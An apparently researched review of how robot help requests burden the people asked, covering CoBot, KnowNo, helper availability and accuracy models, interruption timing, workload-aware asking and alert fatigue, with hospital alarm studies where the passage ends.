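# Human-side costs of robot help requests: alert fatigue, unreliable answers and absent supervisors

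## How robots ask for help and what they assume about the helper

A help request is a message in which a robot asks a person for information, a decision or a physical action before it goes on. Engineers build robots to ask for help because every robot meets situations it cannot handle, such as a door it has no hand to open, a corridor it does not recognise or an instruction that fits two objects equally well. A robot that asks can finish tasks it could not finish alone and avoid some mistakes, but only if the person notices the request, has time for it and answers it correctly. Roboticists have put most of their effort into the robot's side, especially when it should ask, and until recently many of them took the human side for granted.

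CoBot, an office robot from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, is a wheeled base with sensors and a touch screen. It has no arms, so it cannot press lift buttons and asks people for help instead. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes its requests. The robot stops outside the lift and asks whoever is there to "Please push the up/down button". It asks which of the two lifts is going its way, and then asks the person to hold the door while it drives in. Inside, it asks someone to press the button for its floor and to tell it when they get there. One ride requires five small favours from people who came to use the lift themselves.

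Over two weeks of weekday sessions, the robot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent about a quarter of that time waiting for help: 1 hour and 2 minutes for help with the lift, and 1 hour and 18 minutes for help from the people at the start and end of each task. Veloso and colleagues concluded that the occupants, including those who had never booked the robot, were willing and able to help. Some of that willingness may have come from novelty, since in the first days people followed the robot around to see how it worked. But the arrangement lasted. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) report in *CoBots* that four such robots covered more than 1,000 km in three years.

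### Kinds of request and kinds of helper

A robot may ask a person for a physical action, such as pressing a button; for information, such as which floor it has reached; or for a decision, such as which of two bowls its user wants heated. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, make a similar distinction between doing something for the robot and enabling the robot to do it by telling it where it is or which action to take.

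The effect of bad help depends on what the robot asked for. If nobody presses the button, the robot stays where it is. If a rider names the wrong floor, CoBot drives out, reads a ceiling marker, detects the error and plans a new route, which delays it by a few minutes. A wrong decision is harder to catch because the robot acts on it directly. When a robot defers to a person, it follows their answer instead of its own best guess. If it defers on which bowl to put in the microwave, it may have nothing to check the answer against afterwards.

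A helper is anyone a robot asks for help. Some helpers are supervisors, whose job includes answering robots. When the hospital delivery robot Tug gets stuck, it contacts its manufacturer's support team, and a team member pilots it remotely to its destination, according to MIT Technology Review's *next generation robot needs your help*. A remote assistant is a supervisor who advises the robot from a distance but doesn't drive it, for instance by marking a point on a map for it to steer towards. Users are the people the robot is working for, and they have a reason to help because they want the task done. Bystanders happen to be nearby and have no duty to the robot. CoBot's designers counted on bystanders in lifts to press the button because doing so is little extra trouble for somebody already standing beside it.

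### Asking above a threshold

In most designs, a robot estimates how likely it is to fail, or how uncertain it is about what to do, and asks for help when the estimate crosses a fixed threshold. Rosenthal and colleagues had CoBot ask whenever its probability of success at an action fell below a threshold. CoBot always asks for help with doors because its probability of opening one is zero. For driving along a corridor, the probability depends on how well the robot can determine its location.

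CoBot estimated its position from Wi-Fi signals, keeping several guesses at once. Two signs could warn that it was lost: the guesses were spread too widely (more than two metres, in the tests), or they implied different next moves, such as turning or going straight on. The researchers sent the robot round a schedule of twelve meetings, 818 metres in all, under different rules for requesting help. When either sign was enough to trigger a request, the robot asked for help 62 times and took 2,015 seconds. When it needed both signs, it asked 8 times and took 1,653 seconds, slightly less than the 1,692 seconds it took with no help. The robot and the route were the same throughout, so the nearly eightfold difference in the burden on the helper came from the designers' choice of rule.

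KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known attempt to set the threshold statistically. It was built for robots that plan with a large language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter is that option's score. To find the cut-off, the researchers label a few hundred example situations with the correct option and check how high that option scored. They set the cut-off low enough that the correct option clears it in the desired share of cases, say 85%, with a small correction for the limited number of examples. This technique is called conformal prediction. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that clears the cut-off. If one option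 remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41 and every other option less than 0.1. Only the two bowls score above the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asks which one the user means.

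If the user sets a target of 85%, KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least 85% of tasks, provided that new situations resemble the examples and the robot can physically carry out its plans. This follows because the correct option is among those the robot keeps at least 85% of the time, and whenever more than one remains, the human is assumed to pick the correct one. Ren and colleagues write that the result holds "under the assumption of accurate human help", and they list human error among the matters for future work. Their trials relied heavily on this assumption. A robot arm sorting toy food, which consulted a simulated person's preferences, succeeded in 74% of trials with a target of 75%, against 38% without help, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials and at 58% of individual steps.

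The guarantee weakens if the helper sometimes gives wrong answers. Suppose a robot with an 85% success target asks for help in two-thirds of its tasks, about the rate Ren and colleagues found in an office kitchen, and the helper is wrong one time in ten. Wrong answers can then spoil up to a further 7% of tasks. This lowers the guaranteed success rate from 85% to about 78%, and the loss would not show up in the calibration.

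Newer systems have kept this structure. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should show its user a set of plausible actions. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) work with models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Their robot acts when its predicted uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise carries out an expert's action. They choose the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures, which is closer to what a user cares about than the correctness of single steps. The robot still learns what counts as uncertainty by treating the expert's action as ground truth. The expert also takes part in the calibration runs, so the certified failure rate can hold only for helpers about as good as that expert.

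### The perfect-helper assumption

Each of these guarantees depends on the perfect-helper assumption that the person asked is always present and always right. The assumption is convenient because it lets a designer treat the human as a source of correct labels and concentrate on the robot. It is nearly true in a laboratory, where a researcher is at the keyboard.

Researchers have long criticized what robots assume about their helpers, and they still do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods do not account for how the value of human help varies between situations and users. In their study, twenty people supervised a walking robot while also checking its object detections. Depending on the alert policy, between 47% and 63% of the robot's alerts led to an intervention followed by measurable progress. The remaining alerts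 were not all human failures, because participants could decide that the robot needed no help. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes a related gap in earlier studies, which had not tested how people with different knowledge of the scene or the interface perform when they receive the same request.

Earlier planning models included an "oracle" that the robot could consult anywhere, at any time, for a fixed penalty. The CoBot group made the first thorough attempt to do without this assumption. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) replaced the oracle with office workers because they worried that nobody could afford a dedicated supervisor for every robot. Robots would have to rely on people who were already in the building, and who go to meetings, dislike interruptions and make mistakes.

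Their model is a kind of partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP describes a decision-maker that cannot see the true state of its surroundings, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. If one knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state and the reward for getting there, one can compute which action has the highest expected total reward for any set of these probabilities.

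In the new model, the human observation provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP), asking is one of the robot's possible actions, and the person's reply is an observation. People have fixed places, such as their offices, and the robot can ask a person only when it is there. They tell the robot where it is and leave the choice of action to the robot. Three numbers describe each person:

- Availability, α, is the probability that a request gets any answer in the time allowed. The probability of silence is 1 − α.
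- Accuracy, η, is the probability that an answer, once given, is correct. It equals the probability of a correct answer divided by α.
- The cost of asking, λ, stands for the time, interruption and annoyance that a request causes the helper. The robot's reward falls by λ when the person answers.

A request can then end in three ways. The last column uses one of the paper's test cases, in which a person answers 70% of requests and is right half the time.

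| Outcome | Probability | Effect on reward | α = 0.7, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | α × η | −λ | 35% |
| Wrong answer | α × (1 − η) | −λ | 35% |
| No answer | 1 − α | 0 | 30% |

The perfect-helper assumption is the special case in which α and η both equal 1. Dropping it changes where the robot goes as well as when it asks. Rosenthal and colleagues had surveyed availability in 78 offices of their building, and they computed a route through one part of it to a laboratory. The best plan was a detour past offices whose occupants were more often available. (The paper also gives a method by which the robot can learn α and η as it works.)

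A simplified version of the paper's test problem shows how the helper's availability and accuracy affect the robot's expected score. A robot is in one of two rooms and assigns a 75% probability to the first. The right next move earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and each answered question deducts 1. If the robot acts on its best guess, its expected score is 5. Asking a helper who is always available and always right raises this to 9. If the helper is never available, the robot gets no answer and has to guess, so the expected score is still 5. If the helper always answers but names the right room only half the time, the expected score falls to 4, because the answer adds no information but still deducts a point.

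An absent helper does no harm in this example because the modellers set the penalty for an unanswered request at zero, on the ground that people "were not bothered" by a request they did not answer. As they note, this lets the robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. The assumption is hard to accept as a general description of people. Someone who hears a robot at the door, breaks off a sentence and decides to ignore it has still been interrupted, and a robot with no penalty for unanswered requests has no reason to stop making them. Jiang and colleagues score silence differently. Their robot loses a point if it raises an alert, gets no help and then makes progress anyway, because the alert was needless. If it stays stuck, it gains a point, because the alert was justified. This discourages false alarms, but the score still leaves out the disturbance to the person.

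Rosenthal and colleagues also assume that asking the same person again yields the same observation, whereas a robot with a noisy sensor can average ten readings. A robot that gets no answer should therefore move on to its best action without help. The assumption seems right for what people know, since somebody who is mistaken about the floor will probably repeat the mistake, but it is doubtful for their willingness to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) keeps a running estimate of how likely its partner is to help. In one example, the estimate fell to 5% after two refusals in a row. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

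The perfect-helper assumption can fail because the robot asks too often, gets a wrong answer or gets no answer. All three problems appeared in a small study that predates all of these models, *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003). Eight volunteers each spent about an hour using a handheld computer to drive a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory while it asked them questions, some of which were staged. One man grew tired of the questions after several came in quick succession, and ignored the robot until it refused to move without a reply. A woman whom the robot asked for a safe temperature limit set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". She also missed several questions because she hadn't noticed the flashing light that announced them, and said afterwards that she would have answered right away if she had.

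## What a help request costs the person who is asked

The CoBot planning model represents the cost of asking as a single number, λ, but a request can affect the person who answers it in several ways. Answering takes time. The person's own task may suffer because they lose their place or make a mistake. The request may annoy them even if their work doesn't suffer, and it may make them less willing to help next time. Researchers measure time with a clock, disruption by performance on the person's own task, annoyance with questionnaires and willingness by counting refusals. These measures often give different results, so a robot that looks harmless on one may be harmful on another.

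### Time and disruption

*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) measured disruption with a memory test. Thirty university students each memorised ten related words, such as cities or fruits, then walked to one of several workstations to write them down. Each station required a different colour of pen, which a robot fetched. During the walk, the robot asked a question about the student's destination. Each student completed one round without a question, then fifteen with one. The researchers varied the robot's distance, when it spoke (at the start or in the middle of the walk) and how it worded the question.

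The students' recall hardly changed when the robot asked a question. They remembered 75.3% of the words in the control round, which had no question, and an average of 74.9% to 75.8% in each condition with one. Only one of 27 comparisons with the control round was statistically significant, a fall from 97.9% to 95.7% in the share of written words that were correct when the robot asked from five metres away. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 27 comparisons.

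The experiment's design kept the burden of a question low. A metronome limited people to one step every five seconds, so they could stop and reply without being late. The exchange lasted about five seconds, whereas walking to a lift or leading a robot to a room takes minutes.

Many easy questions can also take longer to answer than one hard question. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared ways for ten adults with paralysis to tell an assistive robot how fast to move, how close to come and how often to notify them. In one method, participants saw two settings at a time and chose the one they preferred. Full coverage needed 153 comparisons, and participants completed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. Describing their preferences in their own words took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average, and they rated it as less demanding. These questions were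 about preferences and came before the robot did any work, but answering a robot that splits its help requests into many small choices could take similar time and effort.

### Annoyance

Mannem and colleagues found that the students in the pen-fetching experiment rated the robot as significantly less helpful in every condition with a question than in the round without one, although their memory was intact. The difference was often less than one point on a five-point scale. The students rated the robot as significantly more distracting only when it spoke from five metres away or asked the open question "What station are you going to?", which made them recite a sequence of shapes while holding ten words in mind. Yes-or-no questions about the destination did not have this effect, and neither did the timing of the question.

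The comparison has a weakness, because the round without a question always came first. Any boredom or tiredness that built up over the next fifteen rounds would have made the questions look worse. The robot also brought the right pen whatever the student replied, so the questions did not improve the result.

Annoyance can be much stronger where interruptions have serious consequences. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital that used a Tug, an autonomous delivery robot that told staff when it had arrived with a delivery. Staff on medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and resisted the robot, while staff on post-partum units made it part of their routine. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that repeats press coverage of the research, describes workers on the post-natal ward calling it "my buddy" and workers on the cancer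 ward finding it extremely annoying. The robot could not tell whether it had come at a good moment, and some staff kicked it. The wards differed in many ways besides workload, so this kind of fieldwork cannot isolate the cause. But it does show that reactions to the same robot and the same kind of message can range from welcome to hatred between wards, which makes a single value of λ for a whole building hard to defend.

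### Willingness to help

*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) used a virtual office to study when people agree to help a robot. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 140 people recruited online each played an IT administrator who goes from room to room maintaining computers. A mail robot that was new to the building sometimes stopped them and asked them to lead it to a room. They could agree, click "Can't Help" or ignore it.

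The researchers varied how busy the player was and how often the robot asked for help. They defined busyness, b, as the minimum time needed to reach the next task divided by the time available. During breaks, which had no time limit, b was 0. When b was 1/7, the player had barely enough time to help the robot and still start the task on time. When b was 1/3, the player had barely enough time for the task alone, so helping meant losing points. The frequency of asking, ρ, was the share of the last five encounters in which the robot had asked for help. Each player's robot asked at a fixed frequency, ranging from one encounter in five to every encounter.

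The robot made 1,260 requests. Players led it to the right room in 29.3% of cases, clicked "Can't Help" in 21.3% and ignored it in 45.3%. In the remaining 4.1%, they helped inaccurately or by mistake, for instance by agreeing and then immediately telling the robot to stop following them.

Busier players were much less likely to help. Frequency had no significant effect by itself, but it interacted with busyness: frequent requests reduced helping when people had work to do and made no significant difference in their free time. Nanavati and colleagues expressed this in a logistic model, which turns a score f of any size into a probability between 0 and 1:

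P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ

Here h is the person's latent helpfulness, a stable tendency that the robot cannot observe directly. It varies between people along a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5.89. The fitted constants are c₁ = −0.05, c₂ = −5.90 and c₃ = −8.60. Because c₂ is negative, busyness lowers the score. The last term multiplies busyness by frequency, so it vanishes when b is 0 and grows as the person gets busier. For a person of average helpfulness (h = 0), the formula gives these probabilities of helping:

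| Busyness | Robot asks in one encounter in five | Robot asks in every encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Time to help and still be punctual (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Time for the task only (b = 1/3) | 7% | Under 1% |

Individual differences mattered as much as busyness. When players were not busy, the model predicts a 92% chance of helping for a person one standard deviation above the average and an 8% chance for a person one standard deviation below it. The players' comments suggest reasons for this. One thought the robot should ask the employees responsible for it, another assumed it should already know the layout, and a third felt sorry for it because "We've all been the new girl once."

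The evidence that frequency had no main effect is weaker than the evidence that busyness had one. Every player experienced all three levels of busyness, but different frequencies were tested on different players, who varied enormously. The data also rose and fell irregularly with frequency, which the formula cannot represent. The whole study took 35 minutes, so it could not detect resentment that builds up over weeks.

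For a robot that plans its requests, the model replaces each person's fixed availability (α) with a probability that changes with their workload and the robot's past behaviour. The robot starts with the average value of h for a stranger, then raises this estimate if the person helps and lowers it if they walk past despite having plenty of time. It may also ask someone it knows little about, partly to find out whether they are helpful.

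Nanavati and colleagues tested this planner with 100 new participants. Each participant met two robots. One used the full model, and the other used a version that left out either individual differences or both busyness and frequency. A robot earned 1 point for each correct room it reached and lost 0.2 points for each request.

| Average per participant | Full model | No individual differences | No busyness or frequency |
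|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Requests that brought help | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Requests refused or ignored | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The full model scored about 1.5 times as much as either alternative and made fewer requests. Most of the requests it avoided would have failed anyway, so the robot disturbed people less without giving up help.

Unlike the earlier CoBot model, this scoring rule penalizes the robot for every request, including those that people ignore. The researchers chose the penalty of 0.2 after simulations because it made the robots ask in roughly a quarter to half of encounters, often enough for participants to notice how they behaved. The penalty does not measure anyone's time or annoyance, and a different value would change the best policy.

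This kind of planner also learns to keep asking the people who have helped it before. Nanavati and colleagues warn that it could burden women disproportionately, since earlier research found that women tend to be more altruistic than men, or that others expect them to be. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. This would spread requests across more people, but some of them would be less likely to agree.

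### Recent, frequent and needless requests

To learn how people might react to an office robot they meet repeatedly over months, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed fifty people about a CoBot that comes to their office and asks them to walk with it to the lift or the coffee machine. Being in a meeting, the number of times the robot had asked them in the past week and how recently it had last asked all significantly affected whether respondents expected to help.

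Survey respondents also imagined a needless request, in which they walked to the lift with the robot and found somebody already there who could have pressed the button. Afterwards, 47% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody had been there. Still, 83% said they would help again at some point. These answers are predictions about an imaginary robot, and people may be less patient when a real one interrupts their work.

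Rosenthal and Veloso used the results to design a rule for finding help. The robot first waits at the lift for a passer-by. If nobody comes, it chooses the office with the lowest expected cost. In slightly simplified form, the cost of trying an office is

T + α[A + w(W + pU + (1 − e)F) + (1 − w)R] + (1 − α)R

- T is the cost of driving to the office, and α is the probability that somebody is there.
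- A is the cost of interrupting that person, and w is the probability that they agree to help. Willingness depends on how busy they are and on how recently and how often the robot has asked them.
- W is the cost of the helper's walk to the lift.
- p is the probability that somebody else is at the lift by then, and U is the cost of having brought the helper for nothing.
- e is the probability that the helper manages the task, and F is the cost if they fail.
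- R is the cost of having to try somewhere else.

The rule counts the interruption (A) even if the person refuses, and it adds a separate penalty for needless help. The survey showed that these factors matter to people but did not provide values for them. In the simulations, the researchers drew each person's willingness at random.

Those simulations compared the rule with a robot that always goes straight to an office. Waiting at the lift first halved the number of offices the robot disturbed on a floor where somebody came to the lift about every five minutes, and cut it by 20% where people came about every ten minutes. It also made the robot's journeys slower.

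Trials in the real building showed that people can be quicker to help a robot while it is new to them. In an early phase, CoBot completed 66 tasks that involved the lift and waited only about a minute for help. By the time the researchers tried the new rule, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before it left to look for somebody in an office. A study that lasts an hour or a week may therefore underestimate how long a robot will wait for help once people are used to it.

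### Choosing a better moment

If people refuse mainly because they are busy, a robot could wait until they are free. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) tested this with 42 people in a mock factory in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*. The participants assembled wooden structures from instructions on a tablet and had two breaks of about six minutes, which the experimenters passed off as technical faults. Meanwhile, a robot kept coming in with a box of blocks and asking for help with its own structure.

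For one group of fourteen, the robot interrupted people at random times. For another, a computer model estimated from the robot's camera whether the person was interruptible, using gaze direction, posture and nearby objects such as a phone or a cup. For the last group, a human operator watched the video and made that judgment.

| | Random timing | Computer model | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
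| Share of requests made during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored (median per person) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the person began to help, when the robot arrived during a build (median) | 48 seconds | 21 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Rating of the robot's timing and consideration, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Better timing clearly improved people's opinion of the robot. It also helped the robot get its own work done, but on this measure only the human operator's timing was significantly better than random timing. Delays were shorter with the computer model than with random timing, but not quite significantly so, and people ignored the model's requests about as often as the random ones.

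The participants themselves completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups, with no significant difference. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues had predicted this from earlier research on physical work. On a computer, a badly timed message can cover up the main task, and experiments have found substantial losses, but someone building with blocks can see where they left off and choose when to switch. The participants also ignored the robot when they had too much to do, so bad timing hurt the robot's work rather than their own.

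However, the measure may have missed a small loss in people's own work. It combined the robot's structures with the person's, and everyone had the same four structures of their own to build. Each group had only fourteen people, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

These results seem to conflict with the pen-fetching experiment, in which timing had no significant effect even on how distracting the robot felt. But the factory study compared people at work with people on a sofa, while the students in the pen-fetching experiment were always in the middle of their task, whether the robot spoke at the start of the walk or halfway. A robot probably gains little by choosing between two busy moments.

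Waiting for a free moment also delays the robot. When participants were building, the human operators held the robot back for almost three minutes on average, compared with 17 seconds under random timing. That delay is acceptable for a robot with a box of blocks, but much less so for one blocking a corridor. The right moment is also not obvious to people. The two operators had the same instructions, but one never interrupted a build and the other liked to approach as the participant was finishing.

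### Putting the cost into the decision to ask

A robot can also weigh a question's expected burden against its expected benefit. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, developed such a method, LinUCB-QG, for a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The arm can pick up food with a fork in six ways, and the best one depends on the food. A banana slice, for example, is soft and needs a tilted fork. The robot can try the one it predicts will work best or ask the user which to use.

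For each method, the robot estimates the probability of success and how uncertain this estimate is. It then takes an optimistic estimate for the second-best method and subtracts a pessimistic estimate for the best one. The result, G, is large when the robot may have ranked them wrongly. The robot asks if

G > w × WL

where WL is the workload it predicts the question will cause, and w is a weight that sets how heavily workload counts. Suppose that the best method has an estimated success rate of 60% and the second best 50%, each give or take 20 percentage points. G is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If w is 0.5 and the predicted workload is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 and the robot asks. If the prediction rises to 0.7, the threshold becomes 0.35 and the robot acts on its own estimate, although it is no more certain than before. A fixed threshold, like those of CoBot and KnowNo, cannot adjust in this way.

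The researchers built a model to predict workload, using ratings from 14 people with limited mobility, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations and 89 other people. The participants did sums or transcribed videos while a simulated robot interrupted them with easy and hard questions. The model predicts the workload of the next question from its type and the questions the person has already been asked. In the feeding trials, the robot assumed the user was doing nothing else.

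Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, tried the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. In most trials it asked for help with the banana and handled the other foods alone. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it increased users' workload 47% less than a robot that always asked.

Participants rated how irritated, stressed and annoyed they were, but the robot's workload score includes only mental demand, time pressure and effort. Annoyance therefore doesn't directly affect whether the robot asks for help.

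Simulations also showed that asking the user for less help can make the robot perform worse. With a workload model trained on people without mobility limitations, the robot asked about 87% of foods and had an average success score of 0.67. When the researchers trained the model on the participants with limited mobility and the therapists, who had reported a higher workload, the robot asked about only 33% of foods. Its score fell to 0.34, little better than the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. People who need the robot in order to eat might prefer answering a few more questions to having it drop their food. The participant with multiple sclerosis rated the workload as low throughout. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues think this may be because the person often asks others for help in daily life. The calculation corrects the perfect-helper assumption only by accounting for the helper's effort,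 since it still assumes that the user always names the best method.

### Questions that save effort

Some questions relieve people of work they would otherwise have to do. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that teaches a household robot about its owner's belongings, such as whose cup is whose and where it goes. Users wear smart glasses that show the robot what they see. In a laboratory arranged as a home, 18 people each tidied away three sets of five objects. With one set, they decided what to tell the robot. With another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the third it asked while they were tidying. It could ask up to three questions about each object.

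The robot's questions did not significantly change users' overall workload. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.13 when users took the lead, 3.01 when the robot asked afterwards and 3.09 when it asked during the task. But users found it much less of a burden to keep track of what the robot still did not know. Their average score for that burden fell from 4.67 when they took the lead to 2.72 when the robot asked during the task. Answering during the task also meant they did not have to remember later how they had handled each object.

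Questions during the task seemed more disruptive than questions afterwards, with average interruption scores of 3.20 and 2.28, but the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. Despite the interruptions, 11 of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task first. One of them disliked the thought of having left something out and said, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot". Another participant preferred to answer afterwards in a comfortable place, and one who found the conversation natural still wanted a way to pause the questions when busy.

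Hu and colleagues compared three ways of teaching a robot, and none of the participants had the option of tidying up without teaching it. Their result therefore shows that a robot's questions can be no more tiring than guessing what it needs to know, but not that the questions place no burden on someone who had no intention of teaching a robot. The participants also worked at their own pace and were teaching a robot that, in the scenario, would later serve them. The office workers whom CoBot fetched from their desks had their own deadlines, and the robot was usually running an errand for somebody else.

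## Why frequent requests get less attention

A person who has already answered twenty requests may give the next one less attention than the first. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention or response to alerts after receiving many of them, especially needless ones. If it affects the people who help robots, a designer can't assess the drawbacks of each request in isolation. A robot that asks more often as a precaution could weaken the response to the few requests where help would prevent an accident.

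### Alert fatigue and similar problems

Someone who ignores a request may be overloaded, which has a different remedy from alert fatigue. Overload means having too much work at once. An overloaded supervisor may miss even the first request of the day, but will answer normally when the other work eases. Alert fatigue depends on the alerts a person has already received, so it can persist when they have nothing else to do.

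The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for the crews of armoured vehicles, traces it to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

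Supervisors' attention can also decline when too little happens. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove this decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. An occasional question from a robot might work like the telephone call, though Mackworth's experiments did not involve robots.

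In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms teach people to distrust alarms, so they respond slowly to true ones or not at all. People can distrust alerts without feeling worn out by them. One hospital clinician told interviewers for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* that the alerts in the electronic records were ineffective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

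In practice these problems overlap. Needless alerts add to overload by taking up people's time, and they also make people distrust the alerts. A study that records only response times usually cannot show whether overload or distrust slowed people down.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator was on board to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

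The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

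The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction in this crash to automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired, and alert fatigue cannot explain the crash because the car made no request that she could have answered in time. Removing nearly all alerts to reduce alert fatigue can lead to complacency, which is dangerous if the person is still supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and installed cameras that trigger an alert when the operator in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

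### Why most requests can be needless

A robot can be good at recognising its own mistakes and still make mostly needless requests. Suppose that 1% of its decisions would fail if it acted alone, and that it asks for help with 95% of those and 10% of the rest. In 10,000 decisions, it asks for help with 95 of the 100 that would fail and 990 of the 9,900 that would succeed. Of its 1,085 requests, only 95, or about 9%, are needed.

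The same result follows from the probabilities:

share of requests needed = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.088

The low figure comes from the base rate, which is how common failures are before anyone considers the robot's uncertainty. Decisions that would succeed outnumber those that would fail by 99 to 1, so even a modest rate of needless asking swamps the needed requests. Catching the last 5% of failures would barely help, since it would raise the share only to 9.2%. Reducing needless requests makes a much greater difference, as these hypothetical robots show:

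| When the robot asks | Requests per 10,000 decisions | Share needed | Failures it does not ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of failures, 10% of successes | 1,085 | 9% | 5 |
| 80% of failures, 2% of successes | 278 | 29% | 20 |
| 95% of failures, 1% of successes | 194 | 49% | 5 |

A designer can move from the first row to the second by raising the threshold for asking. Reaching the third row requires a robot that is better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones.

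Making the robot more competent can make its requests less worth answering. If only 0.1% of decisions would fail and the robot asked at the same rates as in the first row, it would still make about 1,009 requests per 10,000 decisions, but fewer than one in a hundred would be needed. To avoid this, engineers have to improve the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty along with its skill.

With a perfect helper, the robot in the first row is safer than the one in the second, because it asks about 95 failures instead of 80. But it makes almost four times as many requests. Suppose the helper deals properly with every needed request from the second robot, but with only 80% of those from the first, because there are so many others. The first robot then avoids 76 failures and the second avoids 80. Asking more often avoids fewer failures if the extra requests cut the helper's chance of dealing properly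 with a needed request by more than about 16%.

The calculation applies to requests for information or a decision when the robot might have managed alone, but not to physical help it always needs, such as pressing lift buttons for CoBot. A needless request may have been reasonable, because the robot could not confirm its best guess beforehand. But the person who answers still spends time on it and may learn that such requests rarely matter.

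### What nurses and doctors do after many alerts

Hospitals have much more experience of needless alerts than robot users do. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours. Half of the 40 sessions were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. Bedside monitors sounded an alarm when, for example, a child's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen went outside set limits.

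The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. By this definition, 87% of the monitors' clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward were non-actionable. The intensive care figure is close to that in the robot example, where 91% of requests were needless.

Bonafide and colleagues then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes. The modelled times are statistical estimates based on all the responses in each group.

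| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: modelled | Ward: median | Ward: time to answer 90% of alarms | Ward: modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
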